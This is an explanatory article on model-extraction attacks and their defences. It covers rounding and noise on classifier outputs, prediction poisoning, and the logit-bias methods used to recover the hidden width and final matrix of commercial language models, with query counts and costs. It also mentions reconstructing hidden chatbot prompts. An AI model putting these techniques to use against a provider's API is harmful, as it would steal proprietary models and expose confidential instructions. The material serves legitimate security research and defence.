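Instead of returning only labels, a provider can return probabilities but make them less precise by dropping decimals or adding random errors. A two-class probability rounded to two decimals can still take 101 values, so it carries up to 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a label. Extracting the earlier spam filter, which has 820 bits to recover, takes at least 820 queries with labels, 124 with two-decimal probabilities and 62 with four-decimal ones.

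### What rounding does to an equation

Equation solving turns a logistic regression's probability p into the total t = log(p / (1 − p)). If the API rounds p to two decimals, the extractor learns only a range for p, and therefore only a range for t:

| Reported probability | True probability | Total t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.495 to 0.505 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.895 to 0.905 | 2.14 to 2.25 |
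| 0.99 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 4.18 to 5.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.995 or more | 5.29 or more |

The sigmoid is steepest in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so the same rounding error in p causes a much larger error in t when the model is confident. A score rounded to 1.00 gives only a lower limit on t.

The earlier example had weights 2 and −1 and an intercept of 0.5. Three queries with answers rounded to three decimals gave estimates of 2.000, −0.996 and 0.498. The same queries give 1.953, −0.979 and 0.490 with two decimals, and 1.792, −0.811 and 0.405 with one.

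An extractor can recover some of the precision lost to rounding by querying more inputs. Different inputs have different rounding errors, which partly cancel when the extractor fits all the equations together. The error typically falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the API rounds its scores the same way every time.

Larger inputs can narrow the estimates faster, provided the API accepts them. Suppose the extractor in the example also sends (10, 20), where the rough estimates predict a total close to zero. The API returns 0.62, the same answer as for (0, 0), so 10w₁ + 20w₂ must be within 0.043 of zero and w₁ + 2w₂ within 0.0043. From the first three two-decimal answers, the extractor knew only that w₁ + 2w₂ was between −0.18 and 0.17.

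An extractor can also look for the points where the rounded answer changes. The answer switches from 0.62 to 0.63 exactly where the true probability is 0.625 and t is 0.511. Twenty rounds of bisection locate such a point to about one part in a million, which gives an equation almost free of rounding error. A label switches only where t is zero, so an extractor can't recover the scale of the weights from labels. A two-decimal probability has 100 switching points and a one-decimal probability has ten, and any two of them are enough to determine the scale. Rounding therefore protects a logistic regression no better than returning only labels, and it also lets the extractor recover the scale.

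Truncating a score, or cutting off its later digits, hardly differs from rounding it. A truncated 0.62 stands for anything from 0.62 up to 0.63, so an extractor who knows the rule can add 0.005 and have the same maximum error as with a score rounded to two decimals.

Rounding log-probabilities protects a model much less than rounding probabilities does. For a probability of 0.99, an API that reports both classes' log-probabilities to two decimals returns −0.01 and −4.61. Their difference is 4.60, which is within 0.01 of the true total. Rounding the probability itself to 0.99 leaves a range of possible totals more than one unit wide.

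### Softmax models and decision trees

In 2016, BigML reported confidence values to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on softmax models after rounding the probabilities to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened them, but the copies still matched the originals far better than copies made by adaptive retraining on labels alone.

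Decision trees were often more sensitive to rounding because the attack on them uses scores as tags to tell leaves apart, not as equations to solve. A small error in an equation shifts a weight slightly, but if two leaves round to the same tag, the attack can miss the split between them. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees. For two trees, one for tax patterns and one for the importance of e-mails, the attack was not weakened until scores were rounded to two decimals. The tax tree has 51 possible labels, which helps keep its tags distinct, but the e-mail tree has only two.

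Rounding the confidence scores did not protect the regression trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Regression trees predict a number, such as a price, and every leaf in these trees had its own predicted number, so the prediction alone identified the leaf. The provider could round the prediction too, but that would make the answer the customer pays for less precise.

### Exact recovery at lower precision

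Exact recovery of ReLU networks is more fragile because it measures slopes over very short distances. The 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov relies on changes in the output as small as 10⁻¹¹, which disappear if the API rounds its output to nine decimals.

In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this defence and then attacked it. They kept the network's arithmetic at 64 bits and rounded only the output. The original attack produced a useful copy in eight of nine runs without rounding and in none with 32-bit outputs, even though rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion.

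The adapted attack takes steps as long as possible, because a slope measured over a distance of 2R has an error of at most s/(2R), where s is the gap between neighbouring output values. It lengthens the step until the output has moved by about 64 gaps, which keeps the error below 2% of the slope. It also queries the midpoint. If the output there isn't roughly halfway between the outputs at the ends, a neuron has probably switched along the way, and the attack shortens the step.

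| Output precision | Gap between outputs | Useful copies |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 of 6 |
| 20 bits | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 of 6 |
| 18 bits | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 of 6 |
| 16 bits | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 of 6 |
| 8 bits | 0.008 | 0 of 6 |

These results are for networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons. At 16 bits, a step long enough to measure the slope was usually also long enough to switch another neuron. More queries didn't help. On a network with 40 hidden neurons, the attack used 9 million queries at 20 bits, and its average error was 11% of the typical output. At 16 bits, it used 31.5 million queries, and the error was 68%.

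A gap of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is equivalent to rounding to between four and five decimals, so the attack mostly failed at a precision that had not hindered equation solving on softmax models. The standard for success was also loose, since a copy counted as useful if its average error was below half the typical output.

Noman and colleagues conclude that 8-bit outputs are safe and change the output by about 0.1% on average. But in one of their runs, on a small network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack reached an error of about 11% with 8-bit outputs and failed only at 4 bits. It was a single run, but it suggests that the safe precision depends on the network and that a provider can't adopt 8 or 16 bits as a general rule.

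Lowering the precision of the network itself is a separate question, which cryptographers have only recently begun to study. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites only one finite-precision analysis among the earlier attacks on raw outputs. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) ran networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons at three precisions. They gave each method an estimate of the point where a neuron switches and measured how well the method recovered that neuron's weights and bias. The table shows median results for their basic method on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with each neuron scaled so that its weight vector has length 1.

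| Arithmetic | Usable switches | Largest error in a weight or the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 99% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit | 97% | 0.0008 |
| 16-bit | 1.1% | 0.22 |

With 784 weights and a total length of 1, a typical weight is about 0.04, so an error of 0.22 means recovery has failed. Nearly all the attempted switches were also unusable at 16 bits. The spacing of floating-point numbers explains much of this. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart at 16 bits and about a millionth apart at 32 bits. Measuring a slope to 1% at 16 bits would require a step that changes a logit in this range by about 0.8.

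Longer steps made Abad and colleagues' estimates more accurate at 64 bits but less accurate at 32 bits. At 32 bits, rounding errors hid the signs that a neuron had switched, and about half of the lengthened steps ran into a neighbouring region. At 16 bits, the effect depended on the network. Their most elaborate refinement reduced the error in the direction of the weights from about 18 degrees to about 7 on networks with random weights, but increased it from about 52 degrees to about 76 on trained networks. Only 20 trials on trained networks were usable at this precision, so those figures are rough.

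Returning all the logits partly makes up for low precision. When one neuron switches, the slope of every logit changes in proportion to that neuron's weights, so each logit gives a separate measurement of the same direction. At 32 bits, Abad and colleagues reduced the error 13-fold on random networks and 18-fold on trained ones, without extra queries, by combining all the logits instead of using one.

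In the 2023 version of *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez and colleagues warn that small errors in recovered weights grow into larger errors in the predicted values of deeper neurons. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes a partial remedy, a refinement step that doubles the precision of recovered layers from n bits to 2n, up to the limit of floating-point arithmetic.

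Some of the lost precision doesn't affect a copy. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of reading weights from a device's power consumption, found that rounding often gives two nearly equal candidate weights the same partial sum. If two weights always give the same sums, they also give the same outputs, and an extractor can use either.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

A provider can also add a random error to each score. If it draws a new error for every query, the extractor can send the same input many times and average the scores. If the error on a logit has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging reduces that to 0.01 after 100 queries and to 0.001 after 10,000.

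Random rounding has the same weakness. Suppose an API reports a probability of 0.6225 as 0.62 three times out of four and as 0.63 the rest of the time. Each answer has only two decimal places, but the average of many answers approaches 0.6225, whereas ordinary rounding would return 0.62 every time. Noman and colleagues note that repeated queries can estimate this average, so random rounding mainly raises the number of queries an attacker needs.

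Averaging out the noise can still take a very large number of queries, because each extra bit of precision requires four times as many. Bisecting on labels takes only one more query per weight for each extra bit. If the labels remain exact, an extractor who wants precise weights does better to get a first estimate from the noisy scores and refine it by bisecting on labels. Noise on the scores can therefore remove most of their advantage over labels, but it can't make extraction harder than it would be with labels alone. Noise that also changes some labels makes bisection harder, but it gives honest customers wrong answers too.

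A provider could compute the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same noise and the extractor can't average it out by repeating a query. But if almost identical inputs get unrelated noise, the extractor can change the last digit of one feature, or one pixel by a single shade, and average the results, because the score without noise stays nearly the same. To prevent this, the provider would have to make the noise change slowly from one input to the next. The noisy scores would then amount to the output of a slightly different model, and the extractor would copy that model instead.

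For a model with few parameters, the extractor doesn't need near-identical inputs. Any 4,100 varied inputs to the 41-parameter filter give 100 equations per unknown. Unrelated errors largely cancel in the fit, whether or not the error is fixed for each input.

Differential privacy adds noise to limit how much a model reveals about any one training record. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect the model's parameters. As an extreme case, they describe a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about any training record, but equation solving recovers its weights immediately. Tramèr and colleagues left open how a provider could apply differential privacy to the parameters themselves, and how much noise that would take.

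### Rounded weights and noisy logits in language models

Large language models often run with 8-bit or even 4-bit weights, mainly to save memory. In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", Carlini and colleagues tested whether this also conceals the hidden dimension, the number of entries in the hidden state. Their method collects the logits for many prompts and counts how many independent directions they span. On Llama-7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights, it found the same dimension after the same number of queries.

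Rounding the final matrix changes its entries but not its width, so the logits are still weighted sums of the same number of columns and span the same number of directions. Noman and colleagues found something similar in small ReLU networks, where the original exact attack worked almost perfectly with weights rounded to 16 bits and broke down only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights is still made of linear pieces, and the attack recovers the rounded weights, whereas rounding the output turns the smooth slopes into steps.

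Noise on the logits interferes with recovering the final matrix. Carlini and colleagues simulated noise that stays the same whenever a prompt is repeated by adding random errors to logits they had already recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage. They then recomputed the matrix at each noise level and measured its error against the true matrix for GPT-2, and against the matrix they had extracted without noise for ada and babbage.

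Carlini and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between usefulness and vulnerability, but they didn't measure how much worse the models' answers became, so a provider couldn't use their experiment to choose a noise level. Fixed noise may suit language models better than numerical classifiers, because an attacker can get new noise from a classifier by changing the last digit of an input, which usually has little effect on the true score. Adding a word or a space to a prompt also gives new noise, but it can change the true logits by an unknown amount.

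Noise can also mislead an extractor about a model's size. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2's final matrix, with weights too small to affect its predictions noticeably, and fed those columns random numbers. The model then appeared to have 1,024 hidden dimensions instead of 768. If the random numbers changed with every query, averaging the answers to a repeated prompt would shrink the false dimensions but not the real ones, so this defense also works better when the noise is fixed for each prompt.

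### False probabilities with the right label

A provider can choose errors that do the most damage to a copy in training, instead of adding random ones. Suppose the API swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "fox" for the earlier cat picture, so that "dog" gets 0.0351 and "fox" gets 0.2595. The label is still "cat", but a copy trained on this answer learns that the picture looks more like a fox than a dog. Copy B from the earlier example gave "dog" a probability of 0.1, so the true probabilities would raise its "dog" logit by 0.160, while the swapped ones would lower it by 0.065.

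Orekondy and colleagues, who developed *Knockoff Nets*, later proposed a defence along these lines called prediction poisoning. It alters the probabilities to turn the copy's training step as far as possible from the direction it would take with the unaltered ones. The provider can't see the copy, so it has to estimate that direction with a model of its own.

The attacker's simplest response is to ignore the probabilities and train on the top label. A defence that never changes the top label therefore protects the model no better than returning only labels, which made little difference in the earlier copying experiments with two or three classes.

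An extractor may also be able to undo the changes. If the API always swaps the second and third probabilities, the extractor can swap them back. If the rule is more complicated, an extractor who knows it could apply it to their own model and train another network to turn the altered answers back into the originals. This works less well the more often different original answers lead to the same altered one.

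Changing the probabilities can harm honest customers who are paying for them, even if the label stays the same. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 3% of borrowers with a predicted default risk of 0.03 default. On a $10,000 loan with nothing recovered after a default, a risk of 0.03 means an expected loss of $300. If the API reports 0.20 instead, the label is still "will repay" and the model's measured accuracy is unchanged, but the lender expects to lose $2,000.

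Rounding to two decimals would change that estimate by at most $50. It does more harm when events are rare. A fraud filter that rounds both 0.0004 and 0.004 to 0.00 hides a tenfold difference in risk, which the customer may need in order to decide which transactions to check.

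## Commercial language models: rebuilding logits from restricted outputs

Nobody has recovered a whole commercial language model exactly, but the last layer is simple enough to solve for. It is a single matrix that turns the hidden state into logits, with no non-linear step. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix for two OpenAI models and found its width for three more. They needed long lists of logits, which no commercial API returned, so they first rebuilt these lists from the few log-probabilities that OpenAI's API returned.

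### Why logits reveal the width of the last layer

Let s be the hidden state, a list of h numbers, and let W be the final matrix, with one row per token and h columns. The logits are

z = W s

Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b. Suppose W makes the logits a for "cat", b for "dog", b − a for "fox" and −a − b for "owl". Three prompts might give these results:

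| Prompt | Hidden state | Cat | Dog | Fox | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 1 | −7 |

An extractor sees only the last four columns. The third row of logits is the sum of the first two, and the logits for any other prompt will also be a weighted sum of those two rows. The four logits therefore vary in only two independent ways, out of a possible four, so the extractor can conclude that the hidden state has two entries.

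The same argument works for any size. If the logit vectors for n prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, and the corresponding hidden states are the columns of a matrix S, then Q = WS. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, and the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. W has only h columns, so the rank of Q is at most h, however many prompts the extractor sends. It equals h if the columns of W are independent and the hidden states span all h dimensions, which is nearly always the case once n is at least h.

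An attacker can find a model's hidden dimension, h, from slightly more than h logit vectors. In the version of LLaMA with a hidden dimension of 4,096, each vector has 32,000 logits, but after about 4,096 varied prompts every new vector is a weighted sum of earlier ones. This low rank of next-token logits follows from the architecture, whereas the low rank that Golowich and colleagues found across whole continuations is an empirical pattern that holds approximately.

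Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits. Each vector of log-probabilities equals the logits minus an unknown constant that is the same for every entry. This shift adds at most one direction to the space the vectors span, so *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives a maximum rank of h for logits and h + 1 for log-probabilities, where h is the model's hidden dimension. Subtracting each vector's average removes the extra direction.

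### The test on open models

Rounding errors push every vector of logits slightly off the h-dimensional space, so a real matrix of logits never has a rank of exactly h. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how far the vectors spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Rounding makes the singular values after the first h tiny instead of zero, so the researchers sorted them all from largest to smallest and looked for the largest ratio between consecutive values.

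On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, no drop appeared while they had fewer than 2,048 vectors, because every vector still added a new direction. With more vectors than that, the number of large singular values stopped growing. They ran the test on six open models and also measured how well they could recover W:

| Model | True h | Estimated h | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
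| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

Five of the six estimates were exact or off by one. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was further off because the test measured the number of directions that the model effectively used, which was fewer than its full 768. When the researchers inspected the model's hidden states directly, they found only 757 directions at its usual precision. All 768 appeared at 64-bit precision, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest.

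The extractor can normally find the width h from the logits of any selection of slightly more than h tokens, because dropping rows from Q leaves its rank unchanged as long as enough independent rows remain. Finding the width is therefore much cheaper than recovering the whole matrix.

### Recovering W up to a change of coordinates

The logits also contain W itself, in a disguised form. In the toy model, the extractor can simply use the logits from the first two prompts as the columns of a matrix:

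| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 |
| Fox | −1 | 2 |
| Owl | −3 | −4 |

This matrix is W multiplied by G, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden states. The extractor doesn't know G, but can use WG in place of W. In the new coordinates, the hidden state for the third prompt is (1, 1), and multiplying it by WG gives the right logits. In practice, Carlini and colleagues used more than h vectors and built WG from the singular value decomposition, which averages out some of the rounding error.

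The error is the root-mean-square difference between the entries of the recovered matrix and the true one, with G chosen to bring the two matrices as close as possible. A randomly initialised matrix would have had an error of about 0.02, at least 30 times as large as any error in the table.

No extractor can remove this ambiguity completely by sending more queries. Carlini and colleagues prove that for every common transformer design, rotating W and adjusting the earlier layers to match leaves all outputs the same. Rounded weights might let an extractor resolve the ambiguity. If the provider stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, only one choice of G should put every entry of the recovered matrix on a permitted value. But finding that G means solving an integer problem that is NP-hard in general, and Carlini and colleagues did not attempt it.

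The logits can also reveal how a model normalises its hidden state, which most language models do just before the last layer. LayerNorm, a common method, first subtracts the average of the entries, while RMSNorm, the main alternative, does not. The subtraction removes one dimension from the hidden state, but LayerNorm then adds a constant that usually hides the loss. Carlini and colleagues removed the constant by subtracting the average of all the logit vectors, then counted the dimensions again. The count fell by one for open models with LayerNorm but not for those with RMSNorm. It also fell for OpenAI's ada and babbage, which suggests that they use LayerNorm.

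### Rebuilding logits from a few log-probabilities

At the time, OpenAI's API let the user bias up to 300 tokens in one query, and a bias could bring any of them into the top five tokens returned. But biasing a token changes the total that softmax divides by, so the returned log-probability does not equal the original plus the bias.

Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing tokens within a single answer. Let R be the most likely token without any bias, which they call the reference token. Add a bias B to some other token i, and let L be the logarithm of the new softmax total. The API then returns

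y_R = z_R − L

y_i = z_i + B − L

Both log-probabilities contain the same L, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Suppose an API for the toy model returns only the top two log-probabilities. For the first prompt, the logits are 2, 1, −1 and −3, and "cat" is the reference token. Three queries recover all the differences:

| Bias | Answer | Calculation | Logit relative to "cat" |
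|---|---|---|---|
| None | cat −0.354, dog −1.354 | −1.354 + 0.354 | Dog: −1 |
| 6 on "fox" | fox −0.066, cat −3.066 | −0.066 + 3.066 − 6 | Fox: −3 |
| 6 on "owl" | owl −0.420, cat −1.420 | −0.420 + 1.420 − 6 | Owl: −5 |

The extractor now has the whole logit vector, except for an unknown constant added to all four tokens' logits. With top-5 output, each query covers the reference token and four new tokens, so it gives four logits, or 0.25 queries per logit.

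In theory, the reference token is unnecessary, because an extractor can solve for L from the fact that all the probabilities add up to 1. This frees the fifth place for another token. Carlini and colleagues tried this and got worse results, at 0.64 queries per logit and half as many correct bits. With a large bias, the five boosted tokens have almost all the probability between them, and rounding errors are too large for the calculation to recover the tiny remainder it depends on. Finlayson and colleagues, who independently developed nearly the same attack, found the same instability and also settled on four tokens per query.

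An API would leak the logits even if it returned only the top token's log-probability and allowed no bias except −1. In the toy example, lowering the logit of "owl" by 1 shrinks the softmax total by about 0.3%, so the log-probability of "cat" rises from −0.3538 to −0.3508. The size of the rise gives the probability of "owl", 0.0047. This takes one query per logit, but the rise is hard to measure for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in ten million would raise the top log-probability by only 0.00000006. The method recovered about 6 correct bits on average.

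### Rebuilding logits from labels

An extractor can recover the same logits from an API that returns only the chosen token, if the API always picks the most likely token and accepts a bias. The extractor looks for the smallest bias that makes the API choose a given token. That bias equals the gap between the token's original logit and the logit of the token the API would otherwise choose.

In the toy example, the logit for "owl" is 5 below the logit for "cat". The model outputs "owl" when the bias on "owl" is 50, 25, 12.5 or 6.25, but "cat" when it is 3.125. After these five labels, the extractor knows that the gap is between 3.125 and 6.25, and each further label halves that interval. Narrowing an initial range of 100 to an error below one millionth takes 27 labels. The same bisection recovers a linear classifier, but here the extractor changes the bias instead of the input, so it works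 even though the input is text.

Testing one token at a time gets only a small part of the information a label can carry, because the answer can only be one of two tokens. Carlini and colleagues therefore biased many tokens at once. Suppose the extractor adds 1.5 to "dog", 4.5 to "fox" and 4 to "owl", and leaves "cat" unchanged. The logits are then 2 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog", 3.5 for "fox" and 1 for "owl", so the answer is "fox". From this label, the extractor learns that the original logit of "fox" is at most 4.5 below that of "cat", at most 3 below that of "dog" and at most 0.5 below that of "owl". With 300 biased tokens, one label gives about 300 of these inequalities. The extractor combines them to narrow the possible range of every logit, and uses those ranges to choose the next biases.

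Choosing the biases well makes a considerable difference. The obvious choice is to assume that each logit is in the middle of its range and add a bias that would bring them all level. But tokens with wide ranges then win too often, and a predictable winner conveys little. Adjusting the biases so that all the tokens had a more equal chance of winning cut the cost from 5.4 labels per logit to 3.7 and also gave more precise results. Carlini and colleagues compared six methods, all of which need logit bias:

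| What the API returns | Method | Correct bits per logit | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 log-probabilities | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top-5 log-probabilities | No reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top log-probability | Bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Label | One token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Label | Many tokens, middle of each range | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Label | Many tokens, more equal chances | 18.0 | 3.7 |

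The best method using labels needed about 15 times as many queries as the best method using log-probabilities, and its results were five bits less precise. A counting argument shows that the label method had little room for improvement, so a poor algorithm explains little of the gap here, although it explained part of the gap in the early comparisons on logistic regression.

### The fewest labels per logit

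The general bound from the theory of extraction divides the bits an extractor needs by the most bits one answer can carry. Suppose each logit could be anywhere between 0 and 100 below the top one, and the extractor wants it to within 2⁻¹⁸. The range contains 100 × 2¹⁸ distinguishable values, so specifying one of them takes

log₂(100 × 2¹⁸) = 6.64 + 18 = 24.64 bits

If the extractor can bias 300 tokens at a time, the answer is effectively one of 300 tokens and carries at most log₂ 300 = 8.23 bits. The minimum is therefore

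24.64 / 8.23 ≈ 3.0 labels per logit

The best label attack used 3.7 queries per logit, only about a quarter more than the minimum. If the API let the extractor bias every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, a label could carry up to 16.6 bits, and the minimum would fall to about 1.5 queries per logit.

Extraction takes far fewer queries with log-probabilities than with labels because each answer reveals more information. A top-5 answer gives four logits to 23 bits of precision, which amounts to about 119 bits per query. The best label attack got 6.7 bits per query, and no label attack on 300 tokens can get more than 8.23.

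The bound assumes that every value in the range is equally likely and that the logits are independent. Carlini and colleagues call the first assumption unrealistic, since most logits probably cluster around a typical value, and an extractor who knew the distribution could start with narrower ranges. The second assumption fails once the extractor has enough vectors. When WG is known, about h logits determine all the others for a new prompt, so the average number of labels needed per logit can fall far below three.

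Rounding in the server's arithmetic can leak the common shift in the logits, which labels don't otherwise reveal. Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that the winner of a near-tie can depend on the absolute size of the logits, because computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones. They used this effect and ordinary bisection to recover the complete 512-by-64 final matrix of a tiny open model from labels, including the part that the common shift normally hides. This took about 14,300 labels per prompt for at least 96 prompts, and they ran all their tests on servers they controlled.

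### What it cost on OpenAI's models

The number of queries needed to find a model's hidden dimension, h, grows with the square of h. For h = 2,048, the extractor needs about 2,050 logit vectors, each covering about 2,050 tokens, or 4.2 million logits in total. This takes 1.05 million queries if the model returns top-5 log-probabilities (0.25 queries per logit) and 15.5 million if it returns only labels (3.7 queries per logit).

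Recovering all of WG requires the logits of every token for each of the 2,050 prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 102.5 million logits, which would take about 26 million queries if each returns top-5 log-probabilities, or 380 million if each returns a label.

Carlini and colleagues ran the top-5 attack on five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024, after getting the company's permission:

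| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, and later deleted the data. For the other three models, they estimated the cost of recovering the matrix from each model's size.

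The chat format made the gpt-3.5-turbo models more expensive to query. It added about seven tokens of overhead to the shortest query, which has one token in and one token out, so getting four logits took nine tokens instead of two. Carlini and colleagues could offset this by making the model repeat a chosen token several times in one reply. Each repetition lengthened the text before the next token, so every position in the reply served as a new prompt with its own log-probabilities.

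These prices do not apply to current services. After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns, which blocked this method. Google also changed its API.

Finlayson and colleagues studied gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 without OpenAI's help. The API sometimes gave different answers to the same query, as if it were switching between several slightly different copies of the model. Subtracting one copy's output from another's would have given wrong results. The researchers therefore left two tokens unbiased in every query and used the difference between their log-probabilities to identify which copy had produced the answer. The second unbiased token took up one more place in the top five.

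Researchers collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and faulty outputs can only increase the measured width. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. Most known transformers of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number of parameters for each token. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 on the width, but the 4,096 and 7 billion figures are inferred from how other companies build their models.

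For a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary and a width of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting 4,096 full outputs would cost $512 with top-5 log-probabilities and $16,384 with labels. The label estimate seems too low because it uses a base-10 logarithm in the bisection formula, although each label only halves the range. With base 2, a full output takes about 2.7 million labels instead of 800,000, and the total rises to about $54,000. That is over 100 times the cost with log-probabilities, far more than the 15-fold difference in queries that Carlini and colleagues measured. The gap is larger mainly because Finlayson and colleagues assumed bisection on one token at a time.

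### Reusing the recovered space

The space of possible outputs has to be found only once. After that, rebuilding each new full output takes only about h logits. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that, for the model in their cost estimates, this reduces the number of queries per full output from 20,000 to about 800. Anyone who recovers the space could also publish it so that others need not repeat the work.

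This also makes other attacks easier. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct prompts that a user can't see, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. An earlier method used all the log-probabilities at a single position, which would have required about 100,000 numbers for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nazir and colleagues needed only about 4,600 per position to capture the same information, which made it practical to use many positions. They exactly reconstructed 60% of coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, an open model, compared with 17% for the best earlier method that didn't rely on log-probabilities.

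*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits alone were enough to predict, better than chance, properties of the input that the user had not asked the model about.

### Recognising a model by its outputs

Two models of the same width almost never share an output space. In the toy model, the possible logits form a plane within a four-dimensional space, and another model with two hidden entries would almost certainly have a different plane. An output that lies on the first plane but not the second must have come from the first model, and the check doesn't require knowing the prompt.

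Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia-70M saved at different points in training. An output from one version lay in that version's space, but not in those of the versions saved just before and after. A customer could use the same check to learn what a provider had changed. If the logits for a prompt change but the space doesn't, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space also changes, the last layer is different.

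Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to stolen models. A developer who suspects that a service is running its model compares the space spanned by the service's outputs with the space spanned by its own final matrix. If the thief has retrained the last layer, the two spaces no longer match exactly, but LoRA, a popular retraining method that needs little compute, changes a matrix in only a few directions. Yang and Wu therefore count the dimensions of the two spaces combined. For Gemma, an open model with h = 2,048, a rank-16 LoRA update to the last layer can add at most 16 dimensions, while an unrelated model of the same width would add about 2,048.

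The check can't prove where an output came from, because anyone who has recovered the output space can make up new logit vectors inside it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) propose a stricter test in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. It uses the fact that normalisation gives every hidden state the same length before some fixed scaling and shifting. In the toy model, hidden states of equal length form a circle, which W stretches into an ellipse. Real outputs therefore lie on a particular curved surface within the output space, and a made-up vector would almost certainly miss it.

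In tests on four open models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the surface of the model that produced them than to the surfaces of the other models. The test even distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the last version saved before it.

Recovering the surface is much harder than recovering the space. An ellipse in a plane has five unknowns, so five points determine it. In h dimensions, an ellipsoid has h(h + 3)/2 unknowns, so the extractor needs about that many outputs, compared with about h for the space. The 2025 paper estimates that these outputs would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. The computation is a bigger obstacle because its running time grows with the sixth power of h. The researchers completed it for a model with h = 64. They extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical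 model with 70 billion parameters, but they describe this figure as only a rough guide.

An extractor who recovered the surface would also know W up to a rotation instead of an arbitrary G, which would remove about half of the h² unknowns in G. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this step on Pythia-14M but considered it impractical for large commercial models.

All these checks need log-probabilities. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) addresses services that return only text. It identifies a model by sending trivial prompts many times and recording how often each one-token answer comes up, using these statistics instead of the exact geometry.

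### One layer of many

The recovered matrix, WG, is a small part of a model. With a vocabulary of 32,000, it has about 131 million entries in LLaMA 7B (2% of the parameters) and 262 million in LLaMA 65B (0.4%). It can turn a hidden state into a prediction, but the earlier layers compute the hidden state from the prompt, and the attack reveals nothing about their weights. An extractor who has WG therefore still needs the API to answer any new prompt.

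Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer. The argument about rank works because nothing non-linear comes between W and the logits, while the earlier layers contain many non-linear steps. Attacks on ReLU networks get past such steps with tiny changes to the input, which a text prompt doesn't allow. Logit bias doesn't help either, since it acts after the last layer. Some researchers have begun to look further inside transformers. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) concerns the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of each transformer block.

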